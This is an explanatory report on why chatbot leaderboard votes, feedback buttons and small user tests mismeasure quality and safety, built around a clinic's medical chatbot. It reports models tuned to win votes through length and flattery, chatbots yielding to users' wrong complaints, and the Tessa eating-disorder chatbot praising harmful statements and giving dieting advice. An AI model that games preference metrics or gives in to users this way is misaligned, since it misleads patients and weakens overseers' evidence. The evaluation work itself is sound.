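Arena, a website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has collected millions of votes on chatbots' answers. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a strength, β, using the Bradley–Terry model:

Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

If people tend to vote for longer answers, a model can gain strength just by writing more. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in length and formatting to the formula:

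Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is its estimated effect on votes. For length, z is based on the difference in word count divided by the combined word count, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Each style feature has its own z and γ.

Length had by far the largest effect of the features tested. After controlling for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two smaller models, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Some models had therefore ranked higher on the leaderboard partly because of their presentation.

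Tone affects votes too. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But after controlling for other features, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.0285, compared with 0.2381 for length. Much of the advantage may therefore be due to cheerful answers being longer or coming from stronger models.

People also seem to like answers that look well researched. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. They used a language model to check whether the citations supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Voters apparently rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. If these are per standard deviation, as is usual, one standard deviation more of either kind would raise an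 answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

All three analyses are correlational, so a longer answer may win because it contains a better explanation, and an answer with irrelevant citations may win because of its other strengths. Li and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for length could remove some real quality along with the padding. Miroyan and colleagues found that length had less than half its usual effect when people asked for a simple fact, so voters don't reward long answers indiscriminately.

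In July 2026, Arena began checking facts directly, using automated search agents to assess more than 2 million claims from real conversations. The agents judged 87% of the claims from its general text leaderboard to be true. Models made about five checkable claims per answer, so there were roughly two false claims in every three answers.

The site reported only a weak positive correlation between how much people preferred a model and how factual it was, and called the two largely independent. Most of the models people preferred scored lower when factuality counted for more. This is probably the best large-scale evidence that real users' votes are a poor substitute for checking facts, although the automated fact-checkers also make mistakes.

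Users can now choose a ranking that weights factuality at 25% and preference at 75%, but it is not the default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that factuality isn't weighted at 100% because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make none. If the clinic scored its chatbot only on the share of its statements that were true, the chatbot could get a perfect score by answering every question with "please ask a doctor".

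Arena has also moved further towards measuring what models do. According to its *Product Changelog*, in October 2026 it introduced an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. But in July it had launched automatic rankings that use models based on millions of users' past preferences. These rankings are faster than collecting new votes, but if people's votes favour padding or flattery, the rankings probably will too.

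### Choosing a version because people like it

Ratings become less reliable when developers use them to choose what to release. In April 2025, the leaderboard listed an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 that differed from the public release. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version was one of the models that fell in the rankings when the site controlled for style and tone.

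*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release. Several researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. But publishing only the best of many results tends to inflate a score, whatever the researchers' motives.

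If the 27 versions were equally good, their scores would still differ by chance. The highest score, the only one the public would see, would be about two standard errors above the true value on average.

The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale. Suppose the clinic tried five versions of its chatbot, each on 12 different people, and every version would satisfy 70% of patients in the long run. On average, the best of the five results would be about 10 satisfied people out of 12. The clinic's manager reported that same result, so anyone reading the report should ask how many versions the clinic tested.

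Chance explains only part of the problem, because developers can also train models to suit the voters. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with similar prompts. The model may have become more useful for such prompts, or just better at producing the style that wins. The win rate can't show which, so a team that has trained on people's preferences needs a separate measure of quality.

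### Where users are the best judges

The case for taking ratings seriously is still strong. Only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted, which Miroyan and colleagues give as a reason for letting that person judge the answer. When three experts reviewed 100 of the votes, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may have come from experts not knowing what the user wanted.

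Users can also have good reasons for preferences that look odd at first. In the same data, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others. The researchers found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events.

Style is also part of an answer's quality. A patient who can't follow a correct answer may take the wrong dose, and one who feels insulted may stop asking. Arena defends rewarding style for this reason and is concerned only about style that hides errors. A pharmacist can't judge for patients whether an answer felt cold or addressed their worries.

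Even after the failed update, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits the earlier finding that people's rejections of an answer are more informative than their approval. But people may also reject a good answer, such as when a patient clicks thumbs-down because the chatbot correctly told him that antibiotics won't cure his cold. If the clinic trained its chatbot to avoid every thumbs-down, the chatbot might stop giving that advice.

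How far approval tracks quality therefore depends on what the person is judging and what they know at the time.

| What the patient is rating | Example | Is approval a good guide to quality? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone, clarity or relevance | A question about parking gets a three-page reply | Yes, because the patient knows what they needed |
| Advice whose result they have seen | The clinic was closed at the time the chatbot gave | Usually, if they rate it afterwards |
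| A fact they can't check | A child's dose of medicine | Only weakly |
| Advice they don't want to hear | A warning not to stop taking tablets | Often not, and it may favour the worse answer |
| A version that the team trained or chose for its ratings | The best-liked of five versions | Less than before the team used the ratings this way |

If approval rises after an update, the clinic could check which questions account for the increase. If they are mainly about appointments, the chatbot has probably become easier to use. If they are mainly about whether patients can skip a medicine or ignore a symptom, a clinician should read the answers before anyone reports the increase as an improvement.

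## What do feedback buttons and follow-up messages capture, and what do they miss?

Suppose the clinic launches its chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer, and the chatbot tells a father the wrong antihistamine dose for his son. The clinic will get a thumbs-down only if the father notices the mistake, finds the button, thinks a button is the right way to report it, and bothers to click. If the chances of getting past these four steps are 20%, 80%, 60% and 10%, multiplying them shows that the clinic would hear about only about 1% of such mistakes.

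### How approval can rise while answers get worse

The approval rate is the share of clicks that are thumbs-up. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month and 10% are wrong. Users notice one in five of the errors and give a thumbs-down to 5% of those they notice. They give a thumbs-up to 1% of all other answers, including the errors they miss. The developers then switch to a version that gets 20% of answers wrong, but its explanations are so smooth that users notice only one in twenty of the errors.

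| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors that users notice | 200 | 100 |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 5 |
| Thumbs-up | 98 | 99 |
| Thumbs-up on wrong answers | 8 | 19 |
| Approval rate | 91% | 95% |

Errors have doubled, and approval has gone up. The second version's wrong answers get 19 thumbs-ups and only 5 thumbs-downs.

Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, n the share of errors that users notice, d the chance that a noticed error gets a thumbs-down, and u the chance that any other answer gets a thumbs-up. Then:

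Approval = u(1 − en) / (u(1 − en) + den)

Approval depends on the error rate e only through its product with n, so clicks can't separate the two. A chatbot with 2% errors that users always notice gets the same 91% approval as one with 40% errors that users notice one time in twenty. Collecting more clicks would make the 91% more precise without showing which chatbot the clinic has. Approval also depends on how readily people click. If users of the first version gave a thumbs-up to 2% of answers instead of 1%, perhaps because the clinic had made the button bigger, approval would also be 95%.

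### How often people click

Published rates of feedback button use are low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. The 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages but clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on only about 200 turns, or 0.6%. Each had made more than ten requests, so they had plenty of chances to find the buttons.

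People clicked more often on BlenderBot, an early public chatbot from Meta. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 2.6% of its replies got a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down. But 19% of conversations contained at least one click, and 31% of users clicked at least once. A team could therefore truthfully report that almost a third of users gave feedback, even though 95% of replies got none.

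Asking for a rating gets more responses. In Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize, a competition between chatbots on its smart speakers, the speaker asked people at the end how much they would like to talk to the chatbot again. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that fewer than half of the conversations got a score, because the other users quit without giving one. The scores also didn't correlate with the feedback users had given during the conversation.

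A low response rate would matter much less if the people who clicked were a random sample. Non-response bias, the error that arises when people who respond differ from those who don't, is a bigger problem. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs buttons. Suppose half of the clinic's answers go to regular users, who are satisfied with 90% of them and rate 4%. The other half go to newcomers, who are satisfied with 60% and rate 1%. True satisfaction is 75%, but the buttons will show 84%. If annoyed newcomers were the most likely to click, the buttons could understate satisfaction instead, and the clicks alone wouldn't show which error had occurred.

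Users leave many bad replies unrated. Crowdworkers read more than 6,000 of the BlenderBot replies that users had not rated, and judged 82.5% of them good. If that share holds for all the unrated replies, about 17% of everything BlenderBot wrote was bad but received no rating. That would be seven or eight unrated bad replies for every thumbs-down. BlenderBot was a weak chatbot by today's standards, so the ratio for a current medical chatbot could be very different.

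In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), negative feedback was somewhat more reliable than positive feedback, as in the experiments with false answers. Crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes.

### Why people don't report faults they could have noticed

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why people give each other detailed feedback all the time but rarely give it to chatbots. They interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced in using chatbots for complex work. Checking answers took effort, so some people only skimmed them, which one called "more of a gut check". Others could see that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why.

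Most of the experienced users dealt with a bad answer by asking again. Some started a new conversation, tried another company's chatbot or did the task themselves. None of these actions produces a thumbs-down. Several of the five inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78 respondents hadn't reported using any of ChatGPT's feedback features. The most common reason, given by 35% of them, was that they didn't know about the features. The researchers had recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts, so the figure could well be higher among a clinic's patients.

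Some designs make the buttons hard to find. Frik and colleagues inspected the feedback features of popular AI products and found thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Some products accepted feedback on their websites but not in their mobile versions. Finding the buttons is the easiest of the four steps to improve. When Frik and colleagues put thumbs directly below the answer in their own prototype, all 13 testers noticed them.

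### Serious problems may bypass the thumbs

The same researchers asked 24 eBay staff with relevant expertise to evaluate existing feedback tools, then watched the 13 participants, all eBay users, try the prototype. Each participant imagined a problem with one of eBay's AI features and showed how they would report it. People readily chose the thumbs buttons when an answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. But when the problem seemed potentially harmful or technical, some instead searched the menus for a way to report it, looked for customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. Some thought the thumbs buttons were only for voting.

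If patients behave the same way, thumbs-down clicks will under-represent the faults the clinic most needs to know about. A mother whose child becomes drowsy after a wrong dose will probably phone the clinic or an emergency line, and may never open the chatbot again. The clinic's dashboard could show no harmful answers in a month when its receptionists took three such calls. To learn about harm, a manager therefore has to count calls, written complaints and pharmacists' queries as well as clicks.

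The forms that open after a thumbs-down can also miss harm. In the products that Frik and colleagues reviewed, the preset complaints always covered the quality of the answer but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some forms put those options a level further down. Participants didn't understand the option "Unsafe" well, and they doubted that they could judge whether something was a legal or privacy violation. A patient who only suspects that a dose is too high may similarly hesitate to choose "medically dangerous".

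Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs for all kinds of feedback and adding a separate "Report a problem" option, for example in a menu. Placement needs testing, because a flag right next to the thumbs confused some participants, who couldn't see how it differed from a thumbs-down. Their test shows where people look when asked to report something, but it involved shoppers imagining problems, so it is a limited guide to what worried patients would do.

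### Complaints in the next message

A user who never clicks a feedback button may still type "that can't be right". To do this, the user doesn't have to find a control, decide whether it is the right one or make a separate effort to use it, but still has to notice the fault.

Researchers usually sort feedback in follow-up messages into praise and four types of complaint. A patient can rephrase the question, say that the answer is wrong, say what is wrong with it ("I asked about a toddler, not an adult"), or ask for something that was missing. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes an automatic search for such messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations. The search found feedback in 454 of 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected on the site now called Arena, and in 485 of 1,000 from WildChat, whose users got free access to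 OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats.

Other estimates differ widely. According to *Feedback by Design*, *WildFeedback* (2024) identified feedback in only about 4% of just over a million ChatGPT conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 random WildChat conversations by hand and found that 30 had feedback in the user's second message.

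Part of the gap exists because the 1,000-conversation samples left out conversations with only one user message, which can't contain a reaction to an answer. The definition of negative feedback also matters. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative, reasoning that the first answer didn't fully satisfy the user, but that user may have been happy with the plot and just taking the next step. The clinic could get a complaint rate of 4% or 88%, depending on which users it includes and what it counts as a complaint.

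Automatic detection adds its own errors. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the emotional tone of the Google developers' follow-up messages. It labeled about 7% of all messages negative and 1% positive, so this method produced a signal around 13 times as often as the thumbs buttons did. When people checked 50 messages per category, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels and 75% of the neutral ones. Three-quarters of all messages were labeled neutral, so if a quarter of those labels were wrong, the model missed a signal in about 19% of messages, more than twice the 8% in which it found one.

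The model also tended to misclassify pasted error messages as frustration until the researchers added a step to remove them. A clinic would have a similar problem with patients who write "I feel awful" to describe their illness rather than the quality of an answer.

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to look for feedback in whole conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models can probably do better, but they can't detect complaints that users never typed. About a third of the conversations in Google's logs had only one user message. If the father reads the wrong dose and closes the window to go to the medicine cupboard, he leaves no follow-up message to analyse.

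### Noise or a useful signal?

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints could help train better models. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers in conversations where a user had complained, showing it either the original question alone or the question and the complaint. They then trained two small models on 20,000 of these answers at a time and scored the models on two benchmarks.

On MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, using the complaints improved the score in three of four comparisons and barely changed it in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, it lowered the score in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

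They also found that praise was rare and could be misleading, because some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request. This resembles the above-average approval for potentially harmful conversations with Claude.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it is flawed. They asked a large and a small model to improve answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. A third model then judged whether each new answer dealt with the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share that did from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

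They then looked only at cases where the answer written with feedback had fixed the fault and the other answer had not. An LLM judge comparing the two should always have chosen the fixed answer. In the real conversations, it did so in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. The judge seemed to give more weight to improvements in style than to corrections of content. Liu and colleagues had also relied on automatic scoring, so their tests may have missed some of the benefit of feedback.

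A complaint's usefulness depends on how detailed it is. In a more controlled experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted faults in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about maths and code, and varied what they told the models.

| What the model was told | Faults fixed by the large model | Faults fixed by the small model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| That there was a problem | 90% | 60% |
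| What the problem was | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

A thumbs-down on its own gives the clinic little more information than the second row does. A message from a patient such as "he's three, not thirteen" is much more useful because it shows which detail was wrong.

The results from real conversations warrant more caution. When people checked the judge's decisions about whether an answer had been repaired, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.81 for the planted faults but only 0.24 for the real ones. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.24 is weak. The 34% and 54% figures depend on the same decisions, so the case against LLM judges is also weaker for real conversations.

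The test is also somewhat circular, because the judge assesses whether an answer addresses the complaint, and the writer of one version has seen that complaint. If a patient wrongly insists that the dose is 500 mg, a chatbot that gives in has addressed the complaint but made its answer dangerous. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying a real user's complaint doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and call this measure an approximation.

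The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest because they studied different questions. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on complaints makes a model better at other questions, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps to repair the answer it is about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so it is uncertain whether better evaluation would reverse the earlier training results. The evidence that complaints help to repair answers is fairly strong, mainly because of the planted faults, and the clinic needs to repair answers first.

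### Finding faults and counting them

Even a genuine complaint may not identify a general fault in the chatbot's answer. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, not pointing out a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each complaint should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and the model classified 47.9% of complaints this way. A person who reviewed 165 of the classifications judged 86% correct.

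Suppose the clinic finds 40 complaints in a month of conversations. If the same share applied to its patients, about 19 would point to something that needs changing for everyone, so counting all 40 as faults would overstate the problem. But the count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or mentioned. The clinic doesn't know how many of those there were, so it can't assume that the overcount and the undercount cancel out.

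Feedback is therefore much better for finding faults than for estimating how common they are. If the father writes "he's only three", a nurse who reads his message can look up other conversations about children's doses and may discover that the chatbot never asks for the child's age. But to find out how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose, a pharmacist would have to check a random sample of its answers about doses, including those nobody complained about.

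## Can a user test show that a chatbot is safe?

In the clinic's first test, 12 people received 120 answers and nobody reported a harmful one. Suppose a clinician then reads all 120 and finds nothing dangerous. The clinic now has a better reason to call the chatbot safe, but the chatbot could still give thousands of harmful answers a year in a busy service.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an answer is harmful. If the answers are independent, the chance that all n of them are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

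(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. For the clinic's 120 answers, the bound is 3/120, or 2.5%. With the clustering assumed earlier, the 120 answers are equivalent to only about 43 independent ones, which raises the bound to about 7%.

Drug regulators use the same rule when a suspected side effect never appears in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule works best with more than 30 cases. For 12 people, the exact calculation is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%, so the test can't rule out that the chatbot would give a harmful answer to one patient in five. A team that wants more certainty can use a higher confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends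 a formula that allows this. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

The rule also assumes that someone would have recognised any harm. If the people checking notice only a share s of harmful answers, the bound becomes 3/(ns). Before the clinician read the answers, the clinic was relying on its users to notice harm. If they would have noticed one harmful answer in five, the bound was 12.5% even without clustering. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking two questions about any claim that a treatment caused no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long.

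Suppose the clinic's chatbot will give 1,000 answers a day.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 120 answers include one | Clean answers needed to rule out a higher rate | Harmful answers in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 70% | 300 | 3,650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 3,000 | 365 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 30,000 | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 | 4 |

The second and third columns treat answers as independent. If each tester asks ten questions and the clustering is the same as before, it would take 8,400 answers from 840 people to match 3,000 independent answers, and a clinician would have to read them all. Even if none were harmful, the chatbot could still give one harmful answer a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and how often patients would otherwise get bad advice from a search engine or a friend.

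### Dangerous conversations are rare too

Some of the worst failures happen only when a vulnerable user gets a bad reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 1,500 and 700 people per million weekly users.

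These figures count risky conversations, whether or not the chatbot's replies were harmful. If the clinic's patients were similar, the chance that at least one of 12 testers would show signs of suicidal planning in a week of use would be about 2%. The test would reveal the fault only if the chatbot also failed in that conversation.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, because small differences in method matter a lot when events are this rare. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and an automatic detector correctly classifies 99% of those who are and 99% of those who aren't. It will wrongly flag almost seven users for each one it flags correctly. The company therefore also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations, but the failure rates in those tests don't show how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use. Expert marking is also imperfect, as clinicians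 who scored ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. Clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which the chatbot had failed to offer crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-injury in which it had not intervened. That is about 1 in 6,700 conversations (0.015%), with a plausible range from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300. A sample of 120 conversations would have had about a 2% chance of including such a failure.

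### Who isn't in the test

A larger sample helps only if it includes the people the chatbot could hurt. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* cites reviews of trials of digital treatments for depression and anxiety, in which 60% to 90% of the trials had exclusion rules based on suicide risk. These rules are reasonable because it would be hard to justify giving an untested chatbot to someone in crisis. But a service open to the public usually has no such rules.

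Suppose 1% of patients are at high risk, and the chatbot harms 1 in 50 of them but only 1 in 10,000 of the others. Among 10,000 patients, it would harm about two high-risk patients and about one other. A test that excludes high-risk patients would miss two-thirds of the harm however many people took part, and the rule of three would give an upper limit on the rate of harm only for the others.

The excluded group may also be much larger than 1%. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes two groups of adults who tried a mental health chatbot called Sona. The researchers did not exclude people at risk. In the first group, 81 of 624 people (13%) reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. In the second, which admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 133 of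 650 (20.5%) did.

These rates are far higher than OpenAI's, partly because a questionnaire that asks everyone about such thoughts finds many people who would never mention them to a chatbot. Over 30 days, the second group produced 284 alerts, but only 50 came from conversations, so a team that relied on conversations alone would have missed most of them. Clinicians tried to contact everyone with an alert but reached only 31% in the first group and 42% in the second.

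Testers may also avoid the most dangerous questions. Someone who has a researcher beside them, or who knows that the clinic will read the conversation, may ask about hay fever but not about mixing sleeping pills with alcohol. And an hour-long session ends before most harm could happen. If the chatbot reassures a patient that she can stop her blood-pressure tablets, she may be well when she fills in the questionnaire and have a stroke two years later. She and her doctor may not connect the stroke with the chatbot's advice.

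### Feeling safe

Some researchers ask users directly about safety. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that their own company was developing for people with mild to moderate anxiety or depression. For two weeks, 125 people used it for about an hour a week, and they earned more if they reached that hour. They rated how emotionally safe they felt with it, and the average rating was a little above the middle of the scale.

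That rating is useful because a patient who feels judged may hide a symptom, and some participants found it easier to open up to the chatbot than to a therapist. But people can feel safe with a chatbot that is giving them bad advice, and a frank warning about their drinking might make them feel less safe. In this pilot, people who felt safer also tended to rate the chatbot as more acceptable, but their symptoms didn't improve significantly more than other people's.

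The study also had a safety check that didn't depend on ratings. Software flagged 10 people whose messages suggested they were in danger or a danger to others. Clinicians reviewed each case within two hours and decided that none needed a phone call. This suggests that the alert system was workable, but it checked the participants' state rather than the chatbot's advice. There might have been no alert if the chatbot had told someone to stop taking an antidepressant and the person had calmly agreed.

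The study also excluded people who had recent suicidal thoughts or serious mental illness, or who were in therapy. Of 3,406 people who completed the screening, 184 were eligible, although many of the others failed for unrelated reasons, such as living in the wrong state. Graupensperger and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test people at higher risk. They still conclude that even an early chatbot can deliver "a safe and accessible user experience", but the evidence supports "accessible" much better than "safe".

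### Studies that don't look for harm

An adverse event is an unwelcome medical or psychological event during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. Drug trials record them routinely, but studies of health chatbots often don't. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, of which only two had a formal process for monitoring adverse events and none defined what would count as one.

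Other reviews found similar gaps. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of digital self-help for young people. Twelve described how they assessed adverse events, and eight reported any results. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* reviewed 20 studies, of which three briefly mentioned possible harms and none systematically tested the chatbot's safety with high-risk users. Outside mental health, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* found three studies that reported neither safety risks nor measures against them.

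*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, found no study that attributed a serious adverse event to a chatbot. But it also found that reporting was inconsistent and often missing, so the first finding offers little reassurance about safety.

If "adverse event" is not defined, the same trial can look both safe and unsafe. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* says that no adverse events were noted in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that staff in that trial had to step in 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example after it gave inappropriate medical advice. Both accounts could be right if "adverse event" means an injury in one and a dangerous answer in the other. A clinic deciding whether to use a similar chatbot without staff watching needs to know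 about the 13 corrections.

A user test can also miss harm if researchers cannot follow up with users. In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026), users reported no adverse events during the study. JEM uses prewritten replies, so it is less likely than a language model to give an unexpected reply. But its users were anonymous, and the researchers had no way to contact them later. The surveys were optional, and the main one got 230 responses during a period with more than 8,000 chatbot sessions. Someone who became more ill after using JEM would have had little reason to come back and tell the researchers.

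By contrast, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* asked participants to report any health problem, related to the app or not, and reviewed the reports every week. About 37% of the 322 people who had the app reported at least one, as did 38% of the 209 in the control group. The 37% could have looked alarming without a control group, but the similar rates give no sign that the app caused extra problems. A difference of several percentage points in either direction would still fit the data.

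### A good trial of a system that later changed

Tessa, a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder, gave replies that its developers had written in advance. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) describes a trial that randomly assigned 700 women to use Tessa or join a waiting list. After six months, the Tessa group was slightly less worried about weight and shape than the waiting-list group (d = 0.19) and had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder. This is much stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey, because the researchers measured the women's condition and had a comparison group.

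The developers also reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that Tessa sometimes praised harmful statements (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). When it asked people when they had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when they were underweight, and Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that they could recognise such a moment. So even a chatbot with a fixed script can respond dangerously to something its writers didn't expect. The team made the replies more neutral and, after many such changes, found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments it reviewed from March 2020 onwards, about half of the total. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months, which many clinics could find the time for.

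According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that ran Tessa, then changed the system in 2022 by adding a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa to the public, said that nobody had told it about the change. Cass's chief executive said the change was part of NEDA's contract.

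In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, how it supported people with eating disorders. When she asked for more detail, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

The trial couldn't have revealed this, because the feature that wrote new answers didn't exist yet. A clinic has the same problem whenever its supplier switches to a new language model, because the earlier test results are for a chatbot that patients no longer use.

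Maxwell's case also shows how much the harm from a chatbot's answer depends on the user. She said the advice "might sound benign to the general listener", but it reminded her of what she had heard at Weight Watchers as a child. A doctor who read Tessa's answer without knowing who had asked might have judged it safe.

The head of another eating-disorder charity had already complained in October 2022 that Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks, and that wording was soon removed. In early 2023, NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature, which Cass says it dealt with right away. But Tessa stayed online until Maxwell's screenshots spread on social media. Cass says the snack advice was prewritten, so generative AI may not explain every fault, though one of Tessa's developers denies that her team wrote it. No one knows how many users received such advice or whether it made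 them ill.

### What people do with the answers

User tests can still show what people say they would do after using a chatbot, which reading its answers can't. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave 54 people medical problems to solve with the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. One task was to choose a headache remedy for someone who has asthma and a nut allergy and takes a blood thinner. People asked questions in their own words for up to five minutes, then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that could result from that action.

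People tried 394 tasks and decided on an action in 168 of them. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have been fatal.

| Assistant | Median satisfaction (1–7) | Tasks that led to an action | Potentially harmful, share of all tasks | Potentially harmful, share of actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa | 1 | 8% | 1% | 18% |
| Google Assistant | 4 | 44% | 16% | 35% |
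| Siri | 6 | 78% | 21% | 27% |

Siri, the assistant that people liked and trusted most, led to the most potentially harmful actions. But when people did settle on an action, it was more often potentially harmful with Google Assistant, so Siri didn't necessarily give the worst information. Siri's total was higher because it gave people something to act on far more often, which is probably also why they liked it. Alexa led to few potentially harmful actions, mainly because it rarely gave a usable answer.

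The researchers wrote tasks they knew were too hard for these assistants, and the ratings were based on the worst case. The assistants were also much weaker than current chatbots, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a modern one would cause harm. The study is more useful for showing how people went wrong.

One participant had to find out how much alcohol they could drink while taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. instead of answering, and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until 10. Another had to find out whether ginseng was safe to take with Coumadin, a blood thinner. They asked Alexa to define each, got two reasonable definitions, and decided that the combination was safe. The judges rated both decisions as potentially fatal.

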